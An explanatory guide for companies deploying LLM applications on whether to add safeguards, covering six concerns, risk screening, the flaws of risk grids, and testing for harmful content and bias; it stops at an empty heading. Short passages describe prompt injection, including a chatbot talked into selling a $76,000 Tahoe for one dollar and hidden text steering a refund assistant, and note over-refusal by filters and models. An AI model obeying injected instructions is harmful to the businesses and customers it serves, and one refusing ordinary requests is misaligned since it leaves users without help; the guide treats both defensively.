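# Deciding whether an LLM application needs extra safeguards: content safety, trust, compliance, interaction quality, brand and misuse

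## What the checklist asks and what protection an application already has

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Most people use one through a product such as a shop's customer-service chat or a writing assistant. An LLM application is the whole product, including the model and the instructions, data, connected tools and interface around it. The base model is the underlying model, including any safety training its maker gave it. The provider is the company that makes the base model, and the deployer is the company that offers the application to users. One company can be both, but the deployer is often a business that rents a model over the internet and had no part in training it.

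Before launch, the deployer has to decide whether the base model's built-in protection is enough for the product. For this decision, developer guides commonly list six concerns: harmful or biased content, user trust, legal compliance, interaction quality, brand protection and misuse.

An LLM application can fail in ways that no test of its base model would reveal. For example, an airline might connect a general-purpose model to its flight times and refund rules and tell it to act as a polite travel agent on its website. Even if the provider has tested the model with a broad public in mind, the assistant could promise a refund that the airline does not give. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues for this reason that testers should shift their attention from the safety of models to the reliability of whole applications. The same view underlies IMDA's *Starter Kit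 for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that draws on real-world testing by more than 30 companies.

### What comes with the model

HKU SPACE's *Build safe and responsible generative AI applications with guardrails* reprints an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide that divides the work between the model's provider and the company deploying it. The provider cleans the training data, trains the model towards values such as truthfulness and safety, and publishes an account of how it developed the model. The deployer picks a suitable model, may train it further, writes its instructions and adds checks outside the model.

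Safety training is the deepest layer of protection. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. This gives the LLM a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abuse. Every deployer gets this protection without doing anything, but it is the same for everyone. Cloud-security company Wiz's *What are LLM guardrails* points out that the training takes no account of one application's context or policies. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* acknowledges that models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly prompts them to.

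Providers may also run filters, which are separate checks that block or pass the model's inputs and outputs. The defaults differ a good deal between providers. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, switches filters on for nearly all of them. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the filters check both the user's text and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They grade content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the default cut-off is medium. Other checks look for attempts to override the model's rules and for copyrighted text or code in answers.

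Microsoft's severity scale shows how much a general-purpose filter lets through. Its example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Going by the published scale, the default filter would not stop a shop's assistant from sending that to a customer. Microsoft trained and tested these four filters specifically in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others.

Google, by contrast, turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, "due to the model's inherent safety". Google's *Safety settings* lists filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the rules. Deployers cannot disable protection against a few core harms, including child exploitation. Unlike Microsoft's filters, Google's adjustable filters estimate the probability that a text is unsafe, whatever the severity, so a text with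 a low probability of a very serious harm can get through.

Two companies could therefore build the same assistant and start with different protection, depending on the provider and the settings. Deployers should check that the filters are on rather than assume it. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that ought to trigger them and seeing whether an error comes back.

A model also comes with rules of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to Claude models, including businesses that use them through cloud resellers and those businesses' end users. It bans fraud, malware, weapons design and much else, and Anthropic may warn customers it suspects of breaking the rules, or slow or cut off their access. Such rules deter some abuse, but on their own they don't block a bad answer as the model gives it.

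A provider's terms can also require the deployer to add safeguards. If an application gives individuals medical, legal or personal investment advice, Anthropic requires the deployer to have a qualified person review each recommendation before anyone relies on it, and to disclose that AI produced it. Anthropic also says that deployers who meet these requirements must still follow local law.

Some safeguards that providers publish have no effect until a deployer adds them to an application. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released prewritten safety policies for developers whose products teenagers use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes them as a starting point that does not guarantee teen safety.

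### What counts as an extra safeguard

An extra safeguard is anything that the deployer adds to this protection or turns up from its default, so switching on one of Google's dormant filters counts. Vendors mostly say "guardrail", which OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) defines as a control that detects problems and helps to steer the application. "Safeguard" is wider and takes in people and procedures. The main kinds are these:

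- A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before any user writes to it.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples from the deployer's own field.
- An input filter checks what the user sends.
- An output filter checks the answer before the user gets it.
- Topic limits turn away requests outside the application's job.
- Redaction removes personal data from messages, answers or records.
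- Source checks compare an answer with documents that the deployer trusts.
- Tool limits restrict what the application can look up, change or spend.
- Human review puts a qualified person between an answer and its effect.
- Disclosure tells people that AI produced what they are reading.
- Monitoring looks for failures after release.

### The six concerns

| Concern | Question for the developer | Whom it mainly protects |
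|---|---|---|
| Harmful or biased content | Could an answer hurt the user, or someone whom it describes or affects? | Users and other people |
| User trust | What will users believe without checking, and what happens if it is wrong? | Users |
| Legal compliance | Which laws cover this product, and could an answer or a stored record break one? | The company |
| Interaction quality | Do people with ordinary requests get useful help without a long wait? | Users |
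| Brand protection | Which answers would embarrass the company in public? | The company |
| Misuse | Who would gain by turning the application to another purpose, and what could they get? | Other people and the company |

Harmful content is output that could hurt someone physically or emotionally, such as threats, abuse, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for violence. Biased content treats or portrays people worse because of the group they belong to. It is easier to overlook because it can be written without any offensive words. The AWS guide that HKU SPACE reprints gives the example of a user who asks for a job advertisement for programmers and gets wording that appeals more to men. The user may be satisfied, but the advertisement harms the women it puts off, who may never have used the application.

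As a safety matter, user trust means that people rely on the application about as much as it deserves. The usual threat is hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact. In another AWS example, a user asks who reigns over the United Kingdom of Austria, which does not exist, and gets the convincing reply "Karl von Habsburg". Making users trust the application more would not fix this, and a more confident tone would make the damage worse.

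Legal compliance means the application's answers and data handling follow the laws and industry rules that apply to the deployer. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a banking assistant could give illegal investment advice and how a call-centre tool could include customers' personal details in its summaries. Laws on both exist largely to protect customers. As an item on a developer's checklist, though, compliance mostly protects the company from penalties and lawsuits, and a lawful product can still treat people badly.

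Interaction quality covers whether the application is relevant, clear, prompt and willing to help. The other five concerns are mostly reasons to add protection, but this one is often a reason to hold back, because safeguards can also block acceptable requests. Rehman (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported that real-time bots could not process valid customer information, and a Microsoft moderator attributed this to the default content filters. OpenAI warns of the same effect, which it calls over-refusal.

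Brand protection concerns answers that embarrass the company even when they hurt nobody. In *Don't let gen AI ruin your reputation*, the software vendor Lucidworks describes the social media backlash after the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore. The backlash was a problem for DPD, even though a swear word does a customer little harm.

Misuse is deliberate use of the application for something the deployer did not intend. One common method is prompt injection, in which text typed by a user or hidden in material the model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Zilliz's *Everything You Need to Know About LLM Guardrails* describes a user who tricked a chatbot into agreeing to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The target in that case was the business, but if someone uses an application to write scam messages, the victims are strangers to both the user and the deployer.

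The concerns overlap, and the Tahoe deal could be classed as a misuse, brand or legal problem. Working out who would get hurt matters more than choosing the right category. A company that accepts some risk of looking foolish is risking its own reputation, but when it accepts a risk to users or strangers, it does so on their behalf.

### Where the list comes from

The six-item list appears to be a common composite of reasons that guides have given for adding safeguards, with no single author.

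NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also distributes a toolkit for adding guardrails, gives one of the shortest versions: moderation keeps answers safe, reliable and compliant. It covers applications that fetch outside documents for the model to use, and justifies moderation by the volume of that material. It doesn't mention brand. The AWS guide instead sorts risks by who bears them. Users may get offensive or irrelevant answers, invented facts or bad financial advice, while the business may suffer brand damage or lose confidential information to an attacker. The guide has no separate level for people like the women put off by the job advertisement. It first appeared on AWS's Machine Learning Blog on 25 June 2024, according to AWS News' *Build safe and responsible generative AI applications with guardrails* (2024). It covers all six concerns but doesn't list them together. OpenAI's guide of December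 2023 had already discussed brand guidelines, attacks on the model and over-refusal.

Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* also include a column for when each concern may apply. The templates cover harmful content, copyrighted text and "ungrounded" content, meaning statements that the application's sources do not support. The column does little to distinguish between applications. Chat, question answering, rewriting and summarising appear against all three concerns, and the main differences are that code generation appears only under copyright and that ungrounded content applies to generation from supplied sources. A hospital and a toy shop that both run a chat assistant would find the same concerns listed, because the column sorts by type of task and leaves out who the users are and how much an error would harm them.

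Other guides' lists are similar to the six but not identical. KodeKloud, a training site, gives user safety, bias, regulation and brand as reasons for moderation, and mentions damaged trust and legal trouble. Zilliz's *Why do LLMs need guardrails* cites harmful or biased content, misuse, trust and compliance. McKinsey's *What are AI guardrails* lists brand consistency and keeping to the application's purpose under "alignment".

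Many of these organisations sell or distribute safeguards, which may be why they write more about reasons to have one than about when to do without. Google, by contrast, says that default model behaviour covers most uses and that developers should change the filter settings only if their application consistently requires it. Google has an interest in presenting its models as safe.

IMDA uses a different list: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A tester can measure each of these directly. Brand damage and lost trust are harder to test for before release because they mostly result from other failures. A developer who starts from the six concerns therefore has to turn each one into specific failures, such as "quotes a refund rule that does not exist", before testing.

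### The order of the decision

It is safer to screen, test, choose, weigh and monitor, in that order. A team that chooses a filter first is likely to test only for what that filter catches.

Screening identifies the material risks, those serious enough for this application to need testing. It is also the time to set thresholds, the results the application must reach before release. IMDA places both tasks before any testing, and rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. Testing then shows which material risks the application's existing protection handles. If the application meets the threshold for a material risk, that risk does not justify extra safeguards.

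For each failure that remains, the deployer chooses a safeguard that acts on its cause and weighs what it would prevent against what it would wrongly block, how much it would slow the application down and how much it would cost. OpenAI recommends basing that judgement on measured performance and on what each kind of error would cost the business. Harm to users and outsiders should count too. The deployer then needs to repeat the tests with the safeguard in place, because it has changed the application. Monitoring continues after release, when users make requests that no test set contained and attackers try new methods. If a failure appears then, the deployer returns to screening.

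## Working out which concerns matter for a particular application

Most companies can't afford to test an application for everything that might go wrong with it, so the list has to get shorter before testing starts. IMDA sets out three steps for this:

1. List the usage scenarios, meaning the things people will commonly do with the application.
2. Check which of IMDA's five risks, such as hallucination and data leakage, apply in each scenario.
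3. Judge which of those risks are material, which for IMDA means a rating of medium or high.

IMDA illustrates the steps with a medical chatbot for internal use, which summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice (how urgently someone needs care, and of what kind). The summaries might be inaccurate, leaving out key information or including a made-up condition. In triage, the chatbot might misread symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment. Its triage advice could also be biased, systematically recommending a lower level of care for some groups of patients. A team that considered bias only for the chatbot as a whole might miss this, because the risk differs between the two tasks.

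In its medical example, IMDA treats data leakage and hostile prompts as less of a concern because the chatbot is internal. This is the weakest part of the example, since a referral letter that the chatbot summarises could contain a hostile instruction. Insiders can also do damage. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that one testing firm in Singapore's pilot tried to make a manufacturer's knowledge bot reveal confidential intellectual property. The medical example also leaves out undesirable content, although IMDA warns elsewhere that topics such as suicide and medical emergencies carry higher severity. IMDA does advise running a few simple tests even for risks that are not material, which would catch some of these problems.

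For the third step, IMDA says that organisations generally call a risk material if a bad output could have reputational or legal consequences. Other common grounds are effects on physical or psychological safety, life opportunities, society or national security. Almost any public mistake could embarrass a company, so a deployer that applies this test literally to a public application may not rule out any risks. The test also puts the company's exposure ahead of harm to other people, so deployers should first ask who would get hurt.

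CREX, a startup whose platform prepares carbon reports for hotels, went through the same steps with guidance from IMDA. The platform reads invoices, purchase records and electricity bills to estimate emissions. CREX put hallucination first because a wrong figure would undermine the product's purpose. It also worried that users might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, and that one customer might see another's data. A team that thinks only of outside hackers could easily overlook the risk of manipulation, because the likely manipulator here is a paying customer.

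IMDA's *Team CREX* reports that CREX then tied the model's answers to a verified database of emission factors and added human checks. CREX was not yet formally tracking hallucinations, so the reported improvement in its most important risk rests on the team's impressions. The case is decent evidence that the steps help a small company decide where to begin, but it doesn't show that the reports became more accurate.

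### Starting from a framework or from what people care about

A deployer can take these steps in two ways, both of which IMDA draws from the pilot. "Structured down-selection" starts with a comprehensive risk framework, often one that maps onto regulations, and rates every risk in it for the particular application. The "bottom-up approach" starts with what matters to the deployer and the people affected, and sets frameworks aside at first. AI Verify Foundation found that a full framework gives more comfort when regulatory compliance is a key concern. The bottom-up approach is often faster and more pragmatic, but the deployer may later have to justify what it left out.

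The software company ultra mAInds used a framework to identify the risks of its platform, which searches, summarises and translates a company's documents. AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) describes how a risk-management firm profiled the platform under six headings: legal, security, ethics, performance, safety and sustainability. The firm found high or critical risks under the first four. The legal risks were the most pronounced, and included unclear accountability, confidential data and discrimination.

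The pilot then tested translation accuracy and harmful content. Its scope was limited, and some of the legal risks call for contracts and procedures rather than test prompts, but the framework still did little to shorten the list. The team chose translation largely because the product stands out for translating technical documents with their layout intact, and a bottom-up screening starts with that sort of reason. The framework did help the partners agree on terms. In the profile, "safety" referred to physical injury or damage to equipment, whereas AI developers often use the word for insults and discrimination as well.

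Changi Airport worked bottom-up when choosing which concerns to test in AskMax, its public chatbot for travellers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the airport and its testers started from user safety, public trust and reputation, and turned these into six types of harmful behaviour, plus hallucination and over-refusal. The six types came from a list of 17 that one tester's tool could handle, so the approach still relied partly on a ready-made list. Partway through, the team changed its priorities because simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns that mattered more than it had expected. A deployer should treat its first screening as provisional, since testing may change which concerns matter.

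A team can combine these routes by starting with what its users and other affected people stand to lose, then reading through a full framework once to check for concerns it missed. A deployer in medicine, finance or recruitment should expect to carefully rate every concern in the framework and keep a record of the ratings, because someone will probably ask for it.

Starting from how an application will be used, rather than from its technology, can change which risk comes first. In the pilot, a company that screens job candidates prioritized unfair bias. A chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities had to avoid offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. For Checkmate, which checks suspicious messages, a concern was that scammers would trick it into calling a fraud authentic. Of the 17 applications, 12 were internal and 12 had a person in the loop (AI Verify Foundation,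 2025), so there is less experience to draw on for an assistant that deals with the public by itself.

### What makes a failure severe or likely

An invented furniture retailer serves as the example here. The support assistant on its public website runs on a rented base model that the retailer has not trained further. The assistant answers questions about products, delivery and returns, and can look up a customer's order. It can issue refunds up to a cap without approval, and passes larger ones to staff. The retailer's office staff have a second application, which can only read and summarise the internal documents that employees give it.

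IMDA suggests four factors for judging severity. The first is whether the application works in a high-stakes domain, where a bad answer could damage someone's health, safety or prospects. Selling furniture is mostly not high-stakes, but individual questions can be. If a parent asks whether a tall wardrobe needs fixing to the wall, a wrong answer could lead to a child being injured.

The child in that case never used the assistant, which is why IMDA's second factor covers everyone affected, not just users. Severity tends to be higher when those people include minors or elderly, disabled or emotionally vulnerable people. The third factor is whether the application is internal or public, since a failure in a public application can usually reach more people.

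The fourth factor is which systems the application is connected to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in one that can write to a database. If the summariser wrongly writes "refund approved", an employee reads a strange sentence, but the same mistake by the assistant causes the company to pay out money.

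IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers applications that act as well as answer in more depth. It adds whether the application can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also notes that an error by an agent that executes financial transactions does more damage than one by an agent that summarises internal meetings, a comparison that nearly matches the retailer's two products.

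The framework also describes how the software company Dayos rated each job of its IT support agent separately. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, on its own. For another 30%, it could propose a fix but needed an engineer's approval to carry it out. It did not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The retailer should likewise rate "quotes a delivery date" separately from "pays a refund", because a single rating for the whole assistant would be too strict for one and too lax for the other.

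IMDA lists six factors for likelihood:

- **Human oversight.** Failures are more likely to get through when no person reviews an output before it takes effect. Nobody reviews the retailer's refunds below the cap.
- **Volume.** When an application produces a great deal, reviewers get tired or start trusting it too readily, so having a person in the loop protects less than it seems to.
- **Testing of the base model.** The provider's published results can inform the estimate, but only for what the provider tested. No provider has tested a model against this retailer's returns policy.
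- **Fine-tuning.** Further training can wear away the model's safety training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang explain that this can happen even with harmless examples, because the training rewards doing the task and not staying safe.
- **Open-ended input.** A box that accepts any text invites requests that a menu of five buttons would rule out.
- **Complexity.** Ambiguous requests and reasoning over several steps produce more errors. Returning one item from a discounted set of three is harder than returning a lamp.

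Some factors affect both severity and likelihood. The starter kit counts connected systems under severity alone, while IMDA's agentic framework also counts external connections under likelihood, because they expose the application to text an attacker may have written.

Existing safeguards can distort the estimate too. If a team rates a risk as low because a filter already deals with it, the risk drops off the list and nobody tests the filter. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) has evaluators ask which risks remain under the current safeguards and which would emerge if those safeguards failed.

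The starter kit for text applications doesn't cover all the risks of the retailer's assistant, because the assistant pays out money. In October 2026, IMDA released a separate kit for AI agents after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Chee's (2026) *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that again begins with identifying risks.

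### Where risk grids go wrong

Teams that want a more formal rating often use a grid of likelihood against severity to rate each risk as low, medium or high. IMDA offers this as an option. The grid can rank risks in the wrong order, even though it looks more exact than a discussion.

If both scales run from 0 to 1 and the grid splits each at 0.5, a risk above 0.5 on both scales is high, a risk below 0.5 on both is low, and the rest are medium. Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss, which is the average loss the risk would cause.

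| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Medium |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

B ranks above A although A has the larger expected loss, and C ranks above D although D's expected loss is about twice as large. Moving the cuts would not fix this, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Risks with equal expected loss lie along a curve, but the cells of a grid have straight edges, so every such curve passes through cells with different contents.

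The argument comes from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The results are worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and a grid can then do worse than ranking at random. In both C and D, for example, probability and loss add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every one the grid calls low has a larger expected loss than every one it calls medium. LLM applications may well fit this pattern, with clumsy answers every day and a dangerous one very occasionally.

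Cox also warns that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. JPT's *Risk management* summarises a petroleum engineering paper, which reports that a search found no published studies showing that grids improve decisions.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that nobody can meaningfully measure the distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm, but people can often agree that one is worse than another. That is a good reason to rank severity in words. It doesn't justify the grid, which has to trade severity against likelihood, because a ranking doesn't show how much more likely a less severe harm must be to outweigh a more severe one.

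Expressing likelihood in numbers helps somewhat. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) replaces words such as "unlikely" with bands of odds that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Teams can then use test results to check whether a rating is wrong. They can also estimate how often a failure will happen at a given volume of use. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would occur about once every nine years at three conversations a day, and about five times a month at 50,000 conversations a month.

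A grid is still good for separating the extremes. In the one above, every risk rated high has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and every risk rated low has one of at most 0.25, so the grid never puts the two in the wrong order. This is enough to decide which risks certainly need testing and which need only a few simple checks. The grid can also record what the team believed at the time. However, the order of risks in the middle means little, and Cox rejects using the categories to divide up a budget.

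Even sorting the extremes requires comparable losses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a single grid for different kinds of loss if they can be put in common terms, such as money. A child's injury and an embarrassing screenshot can't credibly be measured on the same scale. It is safer to treat severe or irreversible harm to people as material however unlikely it seems, and to use the grid only for losses the company can price.

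### Screening the retailer's two applications

The table applies the six concerns to the fictional retailer's assistant and its internal summariser. Some of the failures are Singapore AISI's examples of what can go wrong in customer service: made-up refund policies, wrongly processed refunds and false claims to have taken an action.

| Concern | Public support assistant | Internal summariser |
|---|---|---|
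| Harmful or biased content | Material. It could say that a tall wardrobe needs no wall fixing, or refuse refunds more often to customers who write in broken English. | Not material. It condenses text that the employee already has. |
| User trust | Material. It could invent a returns rule, or say that it has paid a refund when it has not. | Minor. It could omit or invent a point, but the original is at hand. |
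| Legal compliance | Material. It could show one customer's order to another or misstate a customer's rights. | Minor, provided that the retailer may share these documents with the model's provider. |
| Interaction quality | Material. It could turn away ordinary return requests and leave customers with nobody to ask. | Minor. A poor summary wastes a few minutes. |
| Brand protection | Material, but a lower priority. It could swear or recommend a rival. | Not material. The summaries stay inside the company. |
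| Misuse | Material and urgent. Someone could talk it into paying refunds that the retailer does not owe. | Minor. Hidden text could distort a summary but has no tool to set off. |

All six concerns matter for the assistant, but the screening was still useful because it identified specific failures that the retailer can now test for and rank.

The most important concerns are refund fraud and the assistant inventing returns rules. Anyone can use the assistant, nobody checks the smaller refunds, and the retailer will struggle to recover money from someone who has disappeared. The cap gives less protection than it appears to because it limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. Someone who finds wording that works can reuse it on many orders or post it online.

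The wardrobe answer needs testing even if hardly anyone asks the question. A grid of likelihood and severity would probably rate the risk as medium because it is rare but severe, and grids are least reliable at ranking risks of that kind. Brand comes last because an embarrassing answer mainly harms the retailer.

The retailer can test the summariser on a small set of typical documents and have people who know those documents compare the summaries with the originals. If the summaries are good enough for the purpose, the application needs no extra safeguard.

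That verdict applies only to the summariser's current use. If the personnel department starts using it to summarise job applications, bias and legal compliance become relevant. If someone connects it to a mailbox from which it can send messages, hidden text in a supplier's document could cause it to send one. Either change requires screening the summariser again, even though the underlying model is the same.

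## Testing for harmful content, bias and misuse

Screening gave the retailer a list of specific failures to look for. Testing shows which of these its assistant already produces, so the retailer should run the first tests before adding its own safeguards and keep the results as a baseline. Otherwise, it should test the real application, with the provider's filters at their normal settings and the order lookup and refund tool connected to dummy accounts.

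Trying out the provider's own chat app is no substitute, because providers build protections into their apps that a company renting the model may not get. For instance, Anthropic runs a small model on its chat app, Claude.ai, that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with helplines. In 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the interfaces most evaluators test differ from the apps most consumers use.

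### Harmful content

IMDA's starter kit has testers check what kinds of undesirable content an application produces, how often, how easily a user can trigger it, and whether the application refuses requests it should answer.

The deployer has to write down what counts as a failure before anyone can count failures. IMDA's definition covers socially harmful material such as abuse, material that is illegal or helps someone commit a crime, and material that breaks the deployer's own policies, such as remarks about competitors. Socially harmful material also includes unqualified advice and claims that something unsafe carries no risk. The retailer's wardrobe answer falls into this category, but a definition limited to slurs and bomb-making would exclude it.

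Test prompts should range from openly malicious to ambiguous to innocent. Existing protections often handle openly malicious requests well, and some applications receive few of them. For example, a furniture shop's chatbot will get many more questions like "Will this stand up on its own?" Some failures appear only after several messages, so testers also hold longer conversations, some with ordinary follow-up questions and some with deliberate nudging, and count the turns before the application produces something harmful.

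The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of answers that break the written definition. Testers should report it separately for each kind of harm, because an average doesn't show which kind needs fixing. OpenAI reported separate scores for two 2025 versions of its GPT-5 model, using deliberately hard cases and a scale on which 1 is perfect. The August version scored 0.93 on extremism but only 0.27 on mental health. The October version scored 0.93 on mental health.

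An application can pass every test and still fail in use. One that fails on one in every 100 prompts of some kind has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. Since one bad answer about a wardrobe could lead to a child being injured, the retailer should ask that question in many different wordings and run each wording several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

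Testers also need a way to grade the answers. Ready-made classifiers, models that sort text into categories, can check for common problems such as hate and violence, but not for failures specific to a furniture shop. A second LLM can check for those if it has a clear written marking scheme. IMDA also strongly encourages human review, starting with a sample of borderline answers and expanding to all of them if the sample reveals serious problems.

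Synapxe, Singapore's health-technology agency, had the testing firm AIDX combine several of these methods to test a public chatbot that gives health information. AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts, and found that the tests needed to include realistic user behaviour as well as synthetic prompts. It scored answers on a five-point scale from full refusal, which counted as safest, to full compliance with an inappropriate request, so a chatbot that refused everything would get the safest score.

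For this reason IMDA wants a second, usually smaller set of legitimate requests, to measure over-refusal. One public set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe prompts, and 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse. It suits general chatbots better than the retailer's assistant, which might refuse a harmless question because it has nothing to do with furniture. That refusal would be scored as a fault. The retailer would learn more by asking its assistant which kitchen knife is sharpest, or how to kill woodworm in an old table.

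### Where public benchmarks stop fitting

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers. A good one saves work and lets a team compare its product with others. IMDA suggests AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, for testing common harms in a Western setting. Its public part has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories, and the full set has 24,000 prompts.

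IMDA also warns that nobody has adapted AILuminate to Singapore or its neighbours. Laws differ between countries, so an application in Thailand may have to treat mockery of the monarchy as undesirable content. Slang differs too, and RabakBench, a benchmark from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, covers Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local form of English. One of its prompts asks the model to continue a chat in which someone offers illegal vape pods through a local marketplace app and suggests meeting in a station toilet. A benchmark author unfamiliar with Singapore might not recognise the offer as a crime or think to test for it.

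The classifiers that grade answers have the same weakness. GovTech built its own, LionGuard 2, which can work as a filter or a grader. In *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, Thian reports that one of its developers said Western moderation systems fall short in Singapore because people there speak Singlish and switch between languages. In the developers' tests, LionGuard 2 scored 87% overall on F1, up from 58.4% for the previous version. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The score was 88% for Chinese but 78% for Malay, and some commercial products did slightly better than LionGuard 2 in Tamil. Even a grader built for local use therefore needs human spot checks in each language.

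No public benchmark contains a particular company's policies. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on culture, race, religion and general safety from its experience in those markets. AIDX then used LLMs to turn them into 680 hostile prompts and combined these with ten known attack techniques. According to IMDA's account, the quality of the original questions was key. A small team could manage 68 questions, and the retailer could base many of its own on old complaints.

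### Demeaning language and unfair decisions

"Bias" covers two failures that need different tests. An application can produce language that demeans or stereotypes a group, or it can make worse decisions about members of a group while staying polite. A reader can often spot demeaning language in a single answer, so it belongs with the harmful-content tests. To detect unfair decisions, the tester has to compare cases, because a refused refund looks the same whether or not the customer's poor English had anything to do with it.

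Parity testing compares outcomes across groups. The tester gathers realistic cases, has people decide the correct outcome of each, runs them all through the application, and counts the errors in each group. Suppose the retailer does this with 400 refund requests, half in fluent English and half in broken English, after staff have decided which ones are valid.

| | Fluent English | Broken English |
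|---|---|---|
| Valid requests that the assistant granted | 114 of 120 (95%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Invalid requests that the assistant granted | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All requests that the assistant granted | 118 of 200 (59%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Under the four-fifths rule, a common yardstick from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a gap should be investigated if a group's success rate is less than 80% of the reference group's. In IMDA's example, a company hires 50 of 100 applicants from a majority group and 30 of 100 from a minority, so the ratio is 60%. The retailer's ratio is 50% divided by 59%, or about 85%, which passes. Yet its assistant is four times as likely to refuse a valid request in broken English (20%) as one in fluent English (5%).

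The ratio can look even better while the assistant gets worse. If the assistant also paid 22 of the 80 invalid requests written in broken English, it would grant 118 requests in each group and the ratio would be 1. It would make far more mistakes about one group, but the ratio would not show them because the invalid requests it paid would offset the valid ones it refused.

The choice of measure therefore matters as much as the test. A deployer mainly worried about rejecting valid requests can compare the share of valid requests granted in each group. Requiring these shares to match is called true positive rate parity. IMDA considers this measure safer when a person reviews the approvals, because it ignores wrongly approved requests. Nobody reviews the retailer's smaller refunds, so the retailer should also compare the share of invalid requests granted. Requiring both shares to match across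 groups is called equalised odds.

These measures can conflict. Suppose that 60% of one group's requests are valid but only 30% of another's, and that the assistant grants 95% of valid requests and 5% of invalid ones in both groups. It then grants 59% of the first group's requests and 32% of the second's. The ratio is 54%, below four-fifths, although customers with equally valid requests have the same chance of approval in both groups. IMDA cites a theorem that no system can achieve every desirable kind of fairness at once. A deployer should choose its measure before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick one it passes.

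Parity testing also depends on having enough requests and fair staff decisions to compare against. If the retailer had only 20 valid requests in each group, it would get the same percentages from 19 and 16 approvals, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The test only compares the assistant with the staff's decisions, so if staff have always been harder on people who write badly, an assistant that copies them will look accurate.

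Perturbation testing does not require knowing the correct answers. The tester changes one attribute that should not matter, runs the case again and checks whether the outcome changes. The retailer could take 100 requests in fluent English, rewrite each in broken English with the same facts, and submit both versions. Suppose 12 decisions change, ten from granted to refused and two the other way. The flip rate is 12%, and the direction of the changes suggests bias against broken English, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the wording made no difference.

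The retailer should also resubmit the original requests unchanged. If about as many decisions change as with the rewritten requests, the assistant is simply inconsistent, and IMDA advises fixing that before drawing conclusions about bias. Someone also has to check that the rewritten requests kept every relevant detail.

Direct swaps miss some of the ways an application can infer who a person is. IMDA points out that "completed National Service" on a Singaporean CV suggests a male citizen, and that names can hint at gender, race or religion. Some problems may appear only when attributes are combined, for example when an applicant is both a woman and a carer. The application's explanation can also become stereotyped even when its decision stays the same.

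Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose tool scores job applicants' answers to interview questions, used elements of both methods. The testing firm Asenion created synthetic candidates who differed in gender and race but gave identical answers, then applied the four-fifths rule to the scores. Any gap in scores had to come from the demographic details. But this test can't detect whether the tool marks people down for how they tend to express themselves, which is the retailer's worry. Testing for that would require real answers from different groups.

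### What practitioners say about published bias measures

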